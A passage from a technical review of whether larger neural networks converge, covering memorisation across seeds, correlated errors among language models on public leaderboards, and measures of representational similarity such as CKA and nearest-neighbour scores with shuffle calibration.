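In *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023) estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes, using 400 random subsets of the training data for each setting. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers, then fell slightly as depth increased to 110. The 20-layer networks already fitted nearly all their training images, but deeper networks kept improving on images left out of training, so the gap between training and held-out accuracy narrowed. On ImageNet, the networks never fitted all the training data, and the average score rose throughout.

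Lukasik and colleagues summarise their results by saying that most examples become less memorised in larger models. Their counts for CIFAR-100 are less one-sided, and depend on how small a change they ignore:

| Memorisation score as depth increases | Ignoring changes below 0.05 | Ignoring changes below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rises | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falls | 14.5% | 10.5% |
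| Rises, then falls | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

With the stricter threshold, 46% of examples eventually become less memorised and 17.5% only become more memorised. With the looser threshold, the two groups are about equal in size.

The clearer trend is that scores move towards 0 and 1, which should make runs more consistent about which left-out images they get right. In networks that fit all their training data, the probability that exactly one of two runs is right on a left-out image is 50% if the image's score is 0.5, but only 18% if it is 0.1 or 0.9. This is indirect evidence about the effect of seeds, since these runs also differed in their training data. With 100 classes, two runs can also give different wrong labels to the same image.

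Images whose scores kept rising were often mislabelled or showed more than one object, such as a sunflower with a bee on it. The 110-layer network's predictions for them were arguably as reasonable as the official labels. Larger networks may be agreeing with one another on such images while disagreeing with the labels. When Lukasik and colleagues trained a 32-layer network on a 110-layer network's outputs instead of the labels, memorisation fell, and 97% of the images affected were ones whose scores had kept rising.

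### Agreement on memorised examples and on unseen ones

All runs that memorise a training example give the same answer on it, but they can differ on nearby inputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, show this in an extreme case. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained 20 networks on the same labels from different starting weights. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across starting weights, the predicted label for a test image was spread evenly over the ten classes.

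If the memorising networks had all given each new image the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity, they would have agreed on test images too. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either training or test images. Attri and Guth used fairly wide networks and μP, so moderate width did not make the memorising networks compute the same function. However, the study did not compare disagreement across widths.

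Natural data lie between these cases. The 888 CIFAR-100 test images in Feldman and Zhang's influential pairs each had a similar, memorised image in the training set. Networks trained on the full set got 72% of these test images right on average, although such networks typically fit 95–100% of their training images. Some of the remaining 28% may be images that every run gets wrong, but networks apply a memorised label less reliably to similar images than to the memorised image itself.

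### Passages that language models memorise

For language models, memorisation usually means reproducing a training passage word for word, and larger models generally do this more. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) compared 13 models and found one exception, the 14-billion-parameter Phi 4, which memorised about as much as smaller models.

The effect of a single passage on a model is harder to relate to size. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of a text collection. They scored how well a model's loss on a passage reveals whether the passage was in its training data, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. With one pass over the data and 20 tokens per parameter, the score was 0.59 at 10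 million parameters, 0.70 at 85 million, 0.55 at 489 million, 0.65 at 604 million and 0.55 at 1 billion. Repetition had a clearer effect, as two passes over half the data raised a 44-million-parameter model's score from 0.62 to 0.74. The score did not correlate with whether a model could reproduce the text.

*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that verbatim memorisation requires substantial repetition and that models are more likely to memorise text they see late in training. Repetition should lead runs with different seeds to memorise the same passages, because it is a property of the dataset, but the order of the text changes with the seed and should make the memorised passages differ.

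*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) took passages that a model had memorised, filtered them out of the training data and trained again several times. Each new model could still complete some of the removed passages. The number was similar each time, but the passages differed from run to run, apart from a core set that kept recurring. Models with similar memorisation rates can therefore differ in which passages they complete, just as models with similar test accuracy can differ in which examples they get wrong.

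Agreement is stronger for broad categories of text. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which sources contributed most and least to learning in PolyPythias models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The pattern was much the same across three seeds, except in the 410-million-parameter run whose training loss spiked. Changing only the starting weights hardly affected the pattern, and changing the data order may have affected it somewhat more.

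Heavily repeated text can produce agreement even between models that share neither seed nor architecture. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that three models from different providers had memorised largely the same parts of the same books.

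## Agreement and shared errors across developers

The capacity hypothesis predicts that large models should agree more than small ones do, even when they come from different developers and differ in more than their seed. Public leaderboards help researchers test this because they record how hundreds of language models answered the same multiple-choice questions. However, these models differ in training data, later training and architecture as well as size.

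### Adjusting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If each wrong option is equally likely, they give the same wrong answer on a third of that 1%, so they agree on about 81.3% of questions. Under the same assumptions, two models with 50% accuracy would agree on only 33.3% of questions, even though they would still give the same wrong answer on a third of the questions both get wrong.

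The table compares this case with an invented one in which accuracy is still 90% but the errors are correlated.

| Outcome per 1,000 questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 850 |
| Only one right | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 3 | 30 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 7 | 20 |

One measure is how often the two models give the same answer to questions they both get wrong. In the correlated case, they agree on 30 of 50 such questions (60%), compared with the 33% expected by chance. This measure does not show how often the models fail on the same questions.

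Error consistency measures that overlap. It counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, and equals

(observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement),

where the expected value assumes independent errors. In the correlated case it is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduced chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), a score that counts two models as agreeing only when they give the same answer. With one answer per question, CAPA in the correlated case is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) = 0.36. The full version uses the models' probabilities and measures agreement as the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models match.

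CAPA measures whether two models' sampled answers match more often than the models' average accuracy would predict, so two models can compute the same function and still get a low score. For example, two identical models score 0 if they give the right answer a probability of 0.7 and each of three wrong answers 0.1 on every question. Goel and colleagues found consistent trends with several other measures.

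### The comparisons of 2025

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers from two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covers open models, including many that outside developers adapted from the same base models. Stanford's Helm also includes proprietary models.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032, mostly with ten options | 14,042, with four options |
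| Same answer when both are wrong, by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Same answer when both are wrong, average | 42.3% | 60% |
| Pairs above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

When two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate overall. In regressions that also accounted for shared developers, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on these joint errors about 5 percentage points more often than an average pair on Hugging Face, and about 14 points more often on Helm. Sharing a developer added 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing an architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where the architectures are public.

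Model size added very little to agreement once the regression included accuracy. On Hugging Face, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in the logarithm of parameter count agreed only 0.3 points more. Size could still increase agreement through accuracy, which the regression holds fixed, because larger models are usually more accurate. Similarity in size mattered more, as a size difference one standard deviation smaller was associated with about 2 points more agreement. The tiny standard errors in these regressions probably overstate their precision, since each Hugging Face model appears in 348 pairs.

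Some agreement between different developers' models may also reflect undisclosed connections. On Helm, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 official models from the Hugging Face leaderboard on difficult questions across many subjects and on a set of reasoning problems. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then measured each model's average CAPA score with models from other developers in the same group. The scores rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions and within individual subjects. Because the study compared only models from different developers, similarities within a company's own model families cannot explain the trend, but models trained on another company's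 outputs could still contribute to it.

Similarity between models can affect people even when nobody knows the right answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues had 20 language models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms using randomly chosen models, about 20% of applicants received no interview. If each firm had instead picked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have received none. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure does not measure shared error alone.

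Gorecki and Hardt (2025) found less uniformity in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 models, including commercial models and open models with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, on six prediction tasks with four variations of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt for a single model also varied its predictions somewhat.

### When some questions are harder than others

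Adjusting for average accuracy does not account for some questions being harder than others. Suppose two models each get 98% of 900 easy questions and 18% of 100 hard ones right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. Average accuracy alone would lead us to expect both models to be wrong on 10 of the 1,000 questions. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 68, and their error consistency is 0.64.

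Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty. Including difficulty greatly reduced the excess correlation between language models, and some strongly positive correlations became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and judged that difficulty did not explain their trend.

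The new baseline may discount too much agreement. Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty separately for each answer option, using the answers of the models they are comparing. If every model chooses the same tempting wrong option, the analysis can attribute this to the option and find no unusual agreement. When they analysed only OpenAI models on Helm, the models seemed barely correlated. The estimated correlation among OpenAI's models rose as Jo and colleagues added other developers' models, which made it easier to tell which questions were hard only for OpenAI's. They prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement.

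A researcher looking for hidden links between models should adjust for question difficulty, because hard questions are hard for all models. Testing the capacity hypothesis doesn't require this adjustment, because the hypothesis concerns whether models compute similar functions, and failing on the same questions is part of that similarity, whatever the cause.

On Helm, Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or too similar for their method to detect it. But they found two clusters among the Hugging Face models, which seemed to follow the models' origins, such as common contributors and model families. The clusters did not correspond closely to overall accuracy or to strengths in particular subjects.

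### Newer tests

Several studies from 2026 support the 2025 comparisons. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on general tests behaved more alike in a financial task. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) finds a trend in the same direction, using a chance-adjusted measure similar to that of Goel and colleagues.

Strong models do not always make the same errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the two best models, versions of Claude and Gemini, had nearly uncorrelated errors (0.12), while the weaker models shared patterns of error. This result comes from only one pair of strong models on 62 questions.

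Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on true and false claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to judge from a model's internal activations whether each claim was true. With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both probes in a pair accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% and 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was lower for different-family pairs (0.35, compared with 0.42 for same-family pairs), but the share was slightly higher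 (8.9%, compared with 8.4%). Differences in accuracy between pairs largely hid the benefit of mixing families.

The formula also shows that more accurate models can share fewer errors even when their errors are more correlated. Two models with error rates of 30% and an error correlation of 0.2 both accept the same 13.2% of false claims. With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, they both accept the same 5.5%.

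### What shared errors mean for the capacity hypothesis

When a question has one correct answer, the Bayes-optimal predictor of correct answers gives that answer. Two models that give the same wrong answer have therefore converged on something other than that predictor, as different seeds of one model do when they share errors. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, found that two models' internal representations were more alike when both models were wrong than when both were right.

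Models can make correlated errors even when they have reached the optimum. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data left the figure almost unchanged. But suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and two forecasters both say 70%. Both are off by 0.3 if it happens and by 0.7 if it does not. Their errors are perfectly correlated, though neither could have made a better forecast.

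Pretraining also teaches a language model to predict what people write, including their mistakes, whereas tests reward correct answers. If most documents that discuss a question repeat the same misconception, the Bayes-optimal next-word predictor for those documents will favour the wrong answer. Models could then share the error because they are close to the pretraining optimum. This explanation is less convincing for assistants that developers have trained further to answer correctly.

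### Possible causes of shared errors

Mislabelled test questions can make accurate models appear to share errors. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models' real mistakes are independent. If each model gives the true answer to 60% of questions, the two give the same answer on about 36% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each gives the true answer to 90%, the figure rises to about 73%, because most of the questions where both are marked wrong then have a faulty key. According to PromptLayer's *The Unexpected Ways LLMs Make Mistakes*, a summary of work by Bradley, some questions that nearly every model misses reflect flaws in the tests.

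Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain the high average agreement on Hugging Face. For two models that know half the answers to ten-option questions, the same 3% of faulty keys raises how often they agree when both are wrong from 11% to only 13%, far below the 42% that Kim, Garg and colleagues measured.

The format of a test can also affect how often models agree. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for shared patterns in the errors of 24 models after accounting for overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model. After Ali corrected for this, a marginal excess of shared patterns remained, linked partly to two pairs of near-duplicate models. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, many models tended to answer yes, so two models could both accept a claim and also both accept its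 opposite.

Overlapping training data are a plausible cause of the remaining agreement. The models from three providers that memorised the same parts of the same books had evidently been trained on some of the same text. Two models can also inherit errors from a third if developers train them on its outputs. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* suggests overlapping data, similar objectives and training on human preferences as explanations, but does not test them. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more strongly with accuracy in models trained to follow instructions, which is consistent with later training contributing to the agreement.

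The evidence that similar architectures cause shared errors is weaker. The 7.6-point increase that Kim, Garg and colleagues found is partly due to models adapted from the same base model, which inherit its weights as well as its architecture. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that even switching to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, may not make errors much more diverse. The leaderboard studies can't separate these causes because they compare existing models, in which data, architecture and size vary together. Separating them would require training models that differ in only one of the three.

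## Whether internal representations grow more alike with size

The capacity hypothesis is about representations, but most of the evidence so far concerns outputs. To compare representations, researchers run the same inputs through two networks and score how similar the activations are. The two most common scores can give almost completely different results for the same pair of networks, which explains part of the dispute over the hypothesis.

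### Two similarity scores

Layers can differ in width, and their units come in no particular order, so matching activations unit by unit rarely works. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) instead compare how each network relates the inputs to one another. Their score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the vectors that the two networks assign to input i, after subtracting each network's average vector. In its linear form,

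CKA = Σ(xᵢ·xⱼ)(yᵢ·yⱼ) / √(Σ(xᵢ·xⱼ)² × Σ(yᵢ·yⱼ)²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The inner product xᵢ·xⱼ measures how similarly the first network represents two inputs, so CKA compares two tables of similarities. It runs from 0 to 1, and equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues use, needs only a list of the k closest other inputs to each input. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the lists for input i in the two networks, the score is

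average over inputs of (number of inputs in both N_A(i) and N_B(i))/k.

Suppose each layer has a single unit, and the inputs are two photographs each of cats, cars and boats:

| Network | Cats | Cars | Boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 10, 11 | 20, 21 |
| B | 0, 1 | 20, 21 | 10, 11 |

With k = 1, every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score is 1. For single units, CKA is the squared correlation between the activations. Here CKA is only 0.25 because the networks order the three groups differently.

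Conversely, CKA can be high when the neighbour score is low. Suppose network C gives six photographs the activations 0, 1, 3, 100, 101 and 103, and network D gives them 0, 3, 1, 100, 103 and 101. CKA is 0.999, because both networks separate the same two groups by a wide gap. But no photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both, so the neighbour score is 0.

Rotating a layer's activations, reordering its units or multiplying all its activations by the same positive number changes neither CKA nor the neighbour score. Stretching some units more than others can change both, as in the rescaled two-unit network. A distortion that preserves the order of the distances from each input also leaves the neighbour score unchanged, but it can change CKA.

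Older scores use canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for weighted sums of units in one layer that correlate with weighted sums of units in the other. Plain CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score cannot distinguish between some layers at all. For example, if the test has 1,000 images, any two layers with 1,000 linearly independent units each get the same score, because weighted sums of either layer's units can reproduce any pattern of activations across those images.

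### Networks that differ only in seed

In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained groups of five image classifiers on CIFAR-10, at widths from a quarter to seven times the standard. The networks in each group had different starting weights. The researchers used a version of canonical correlation analysis to compare the networks' representations, giving more weight to the correlations that account for more of a layer's activity. Wider networks had much more similar representations.

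The number of units in a layer can itself affect CCA distance, so Morcos and colleagues compared 128 randomly chosen filters from the final layer at every width. They expected any remaining bias to make the wider networks look less alike. However, test accuracy and CCA distance had a correlation of −0.96 across pairs of networks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of width from that of accuracy.

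Kornblith and colleagues confirmed the effect of width with CKA. They also found that, as networks get wider, early layers stop growing more similar at a smaller width than later layers do. Early layers, unlike later ones, were similar even in networks trained on different datasets.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) used a stricter test and found less similarity between networks trained from different seeds than researchers had expected. The test looks for matching groups of units, one in each network. Two groups match if weighted sums of the activations in either group can reproduce the activations in the other. Matches between single units indicate that the networks have learned nearly the same features, while matches only between large groups indicate that the networks differ at least in detail. For example, if one network has units a and b, and the other has a +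 b and a − b, no single units match but the two pairs do. *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations* (2019) disputes that this test measures similarity well.

Very large networks can learn representations that differ from one network to the next. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) used CKA to compare all the layers within a single image classifier. As networks became wider or deeper, they developed a "block structure", a long run of layers with nearly identical representations. The block also appeared in narrower networks trained on less data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its dataset. Representations outside the block were often similar across networks of different widths and depths, but those inside it were unique to each trained network.

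The block arises because one direction of variation dominates the activations and passes from layer to layer. Such a direction also strongly affects CKA. Suppose two networks share ten directions, each with variance 1, and each network also has one direction of its own with variance 10. Half of each network's variance is shared, but CKA is only 10/110, or about 0.09.

Vyas and colleagues may have found such close matches across widths because their CIFAR-5m networks were not large relative to their dataset.

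### Different models, and models of images and text

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how well they performed on a range of other visual tasks, then used neighbour scores on photographs of places to measure how similar the representations were within each group. Representations were more alike within the better-performing groups. Because the models were grouped by performance rather than parameter count, this is only indirect evidence about size.

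"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The vision model represents each image, the language model represents its caption, and the score measures how often images with similar representations also have captions with similar representations. Better language models were more similar to vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1.

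With 1,024 image-caption pairs and k = 10, a score of 0.16 means that 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbours match on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The agreement is real but small. Captions leave out much of what an image shows, which limits the maximum score. Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the score, but they leave open whether the rest of the gap from a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

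### Why larger models can score higher by chance

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that both width and depth can raise similarity scores between unrelated representations.

Width affects CKA because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. In a wide enough layer with random activations, each input is therefore similar only to itself. Two such layers, whether unrelated or partly related, have almost the same table of similarities, with large values on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so their CKA is close to 1. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple random model with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, even though the true value stays the same.

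Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) state the chance level exactly in *From Plato to Aristotle*. For n inputs, it is

√(effective dimension of layer A × effective dimension of layer B)/(n − 1),

where the effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with an effective dimension of 100 have a chance CKA of about 0.10. At 500, it is about 0.49. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width at all.

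Deeper models can get higher similarity scores by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers. If chance scores were independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected maximum would be about 0.12 for four pairs and 0.16 for 768. The actual increase is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

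### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each image goes with a random caption. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, recompute all the layer scores and take the maximum, just as for the real pairs. Several hundred shuffles give a distribution of maximum scores for unrelated inputs. If τ is a threshold that only about 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

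(raw score − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the raw score is below τ. Suppose the raw CKA rises from 0.40 for a small model to 0.55 for a large one, while τ rises from 0.20 to 0.45. The calibrated score then falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability:

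| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for chance | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in CKA was much weaker but still positive, with a correlation of 0.45, while the trend in neighbour scores hardly changed. All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of score, so calibration casts doubt only on whether global similarity grows with size. Gröger and colleagues also found that models disagreed on the distances between nearby inputs. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

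### Shared links and exact distances

CKA differs from the neighbour score in covering the whole dataset rather than close neighbours, and in depending on numerical similarities rather than on which inputs are closest. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues separate these two differences. To compare the whole dataset without using exact distances, they build a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. They then count how many links two models share.

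In the same 204 model pairs, the share of common links generally rose with model size after calibration, much as the neighbour score did. You et al. conclude that global structure also converges, as long as the comparison ignores exact distances.

They then required distances to match as well. Each shared neighbour or link counts for

exp(−|ln d_A − ln d_B|/t),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and t sets the tolerance. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the link counts for 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01. At those three tolerances, the average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the tree score fell by similar amounts.

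Scores fell as the tolerance shrank, as they would under any stricter test. More informatively, the increase in scores with model size also weakened. Larger models' representations are therefore more alike in which inputs they group together, but the evidence that they are more alike in the exact distances between inputs is much weaker.

Shi and colleagues question how much the minimum spanning tree adds, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The other shared links were more common than chance in nearly all model pairs, but showed no established trend with model size.

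### How the choice of test changes the trend

Shi and colleagues also reported in October that calibration can remove a trend present in individual layers. After shuffling, the highest score tends to come from the layers with the largest effective dimension, which may not be the most similar layers in the real data. If the highest shuffled score grows faster with model size than the highest real score, the calibrated trend can reverse.

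The measurements cover four families of language models, each compared with 17 vision models. A trend of 1 means CKA always rises with language model size, and −1 means it always falls.

| Family | Parameters | Trend in maximum CKA, raw | Trend, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B–7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7B–30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B–13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70M–6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

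When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. They also found that calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06 for a version of CKA that corrects for chance by formula, whereas Gröger and colleagues saw the trend in such a score disappear. Shi and colleagues measured trends within each family, while Gröger and colleagues measured them across all the model pairs together.

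Even the neighbour score depends on seemingly minor choices. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before comparing models. For BLOOMZ models, removing this step changed the trend in neighbour scores at the middle layer from 0.84 to −0.92 and also reversed the CKA trend. This result covers only one model family at one depth, but it shows that the evidence for a rise in local agreement is weaker than calibration alone suggests.

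Measured similarity also depends on the number of inputs. An image's ten nearest neighbours are usually much closer to it in a set of 16,384 images than in a set of 256, so the larger set tests finer detail. The median neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on the smaller set to 0.0085 on the larger one. For pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed, the median slope implies a fall of only about 4%. Separate training runs of one model therefore agree in fine detail where a vision model and a language model do not. But all these Pythia models had 410 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether runs with different seeds agree more as models grow.

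### What training contributes

Shi and colleagues also tested which kinds of agreement independent runs reach reliably. They began with a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the preset standard for neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size tested. With weight decay, runs met all three reliably from 4,096 examples onward. More data could not replace weight decay here, because without it the starting weights determined which of many equally good representations a run reached.

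Larger networks depended less on weight decay. In image networks trained on 250,000 examples, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours even without weight decay, contrary to the researchers' prediction. With weight decay, all 96 pairs also agreed on distances.

Differences in training objective can also leave models agreeing on the order of distances between inputs but not on the distances themselves. In an idealised model with a finite set of inputs, two different contrastive objectives produced the same order in 94 of 96 pairs of runs after about 17 billion examples, but the distances still differed after a trillion. This may not explain why real models share neighbours but not distances. Shi and colleagues looked for a smooth distortion linking the distances in pretrained vision and language models, and it explained almost none of the mismatch that remained after a straight-line fit.

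Some similarity exists before any training. In May 2026, Usama and Chang compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, then repeated the comparison with random weights. The untrained models were more alike on both scores:

| Models | Average CKA | Average neighbour score, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

Chance overlap cannot explain the neighbour scores, since the chance level for 800 inputs is only 0.006. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity to shared architecture and argue that training drives models apart. Infinite-width theory makes this plausible, since it implies that untrained networks with the same architecture already grow more alike as they get wider.

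Shuffling does not correct for similarity that two models inherit from their shared inputs. It breaks the pairing between the models' inputs, so the shuffled baseline lacks this similarity and the calibrated score still includes it. Gröger and colleagues found that unrelated random networks score zero after calibration when they receive the same random inputs, but real texts resemble one another in ways that an untrained model can preserve. Showing that training makes larger models more alike would require a comparison with untrained models of the same sizes.

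### Which claims about size survive

The most directly supported claim is that image classifiers trained from different random seeds have more similar representations when they are wider. Morcos and colleagues compared 128 filters at every width, so layer size alone is unlikely to have produced this result. The pattern may not hold when networks are very large for their training data, and it may partly reflect the higher accuracy of wider networks.

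For models of different designs, the best-supported claim is that more capable models are more alike in which inputs they represent as close neighbours. This holds after calibration, but not under every choice of preprocessing. Whether the overall arrangement of inputs also converges is unresolved, and there is little evidence that exact distances do.

None of the comparisons between different models isolates the effect of size. Larger models in a family are usually both wider and deeper, and often more capable. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each provide only three sizes, so a family's results would rise steadily with size by chance one time in six.

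## What agreement in outputs implies about internal structure

Two networks that give the same output for every input can still have different representations, as the rescaled two-unit network showed. How different they can be depends on which layer a researcher compares and on which of the equally good solutions training tends to find.

### Changing the weights but not the function

A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ turns the input x into a hidden representation and W₂ turns that into the output. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because A⁻¹ undoes A, but the hidden representation changes from W₁x to AW₁x.

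Suppose W₁ is the identity matrix, W₂ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and A has rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). The new output matrix W₂A⁻¹ then has rows (1, −2) and (1, −4).

| Input | Original representation | New representation | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |

The original network represents the two inputs at right angles. In the new one, the cosine between them is 0.95.

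*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every set of weights with which such a network reaches the lowest training loss. Across most of these sets, the internal representation can take almost any form. In one task, the network had to link items to their positions in a hierarchy of categories. Braun and colleagues found weights that solved the task perfectly even though the items' representations formed the shape of an elephant and the similarities between them were unrelated to the hierarchy.

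A preference for small weights, such as the one created by weight decay, removes most of this freedom. All solutions with the smallest possible sum of squared weights have the same pattern of similarities between inputs, and their representations differ only by a rotation or reflection. In the 2×2 example, changing W₁ to AW₁ raises the sum of squared weights from 6 to 33. The minimum for this function is about 5.7, and every network that reaches it represents the two inputs at right angles.

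Robustness to noise in the weights has a similar effect. If every weight in the example carries a small independent error, the new network's output has about 5.5 times as much squared error as the original's. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions least sensitive to such noise also share one pattern of similarities. That pattern can differ from the one the smallest weights produce, so two networks can compute the same function with tightly constrained representations that don't match each other.

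Performance on new data and the effect of input noise on the output both depend only on the product W₂W₁, so neither constrains the representation. Low test loss in two networks is therefore no evidence that their internal representations are similar.

Nonlinear networks can also produce the same outputs from different internal activations. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label stayed the same for every training image. They also made changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding units with no outgoing connections, duplicating units and rescaling them. As in the linear case, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when the researchers added noise to the weights.

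### Equal outputs and the last layer

The last hidden layer has less freedom than earlier ones. A language model or classifier usually computes its probabilities as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all possible outputs),

where f(x) is the last hidden representation of input x and g(y) is a vector of output weights for token or label y. Dividing the probabilities of two outputs a and b removes the sum, so

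ln(p(a|x)/p(b|x)) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x).

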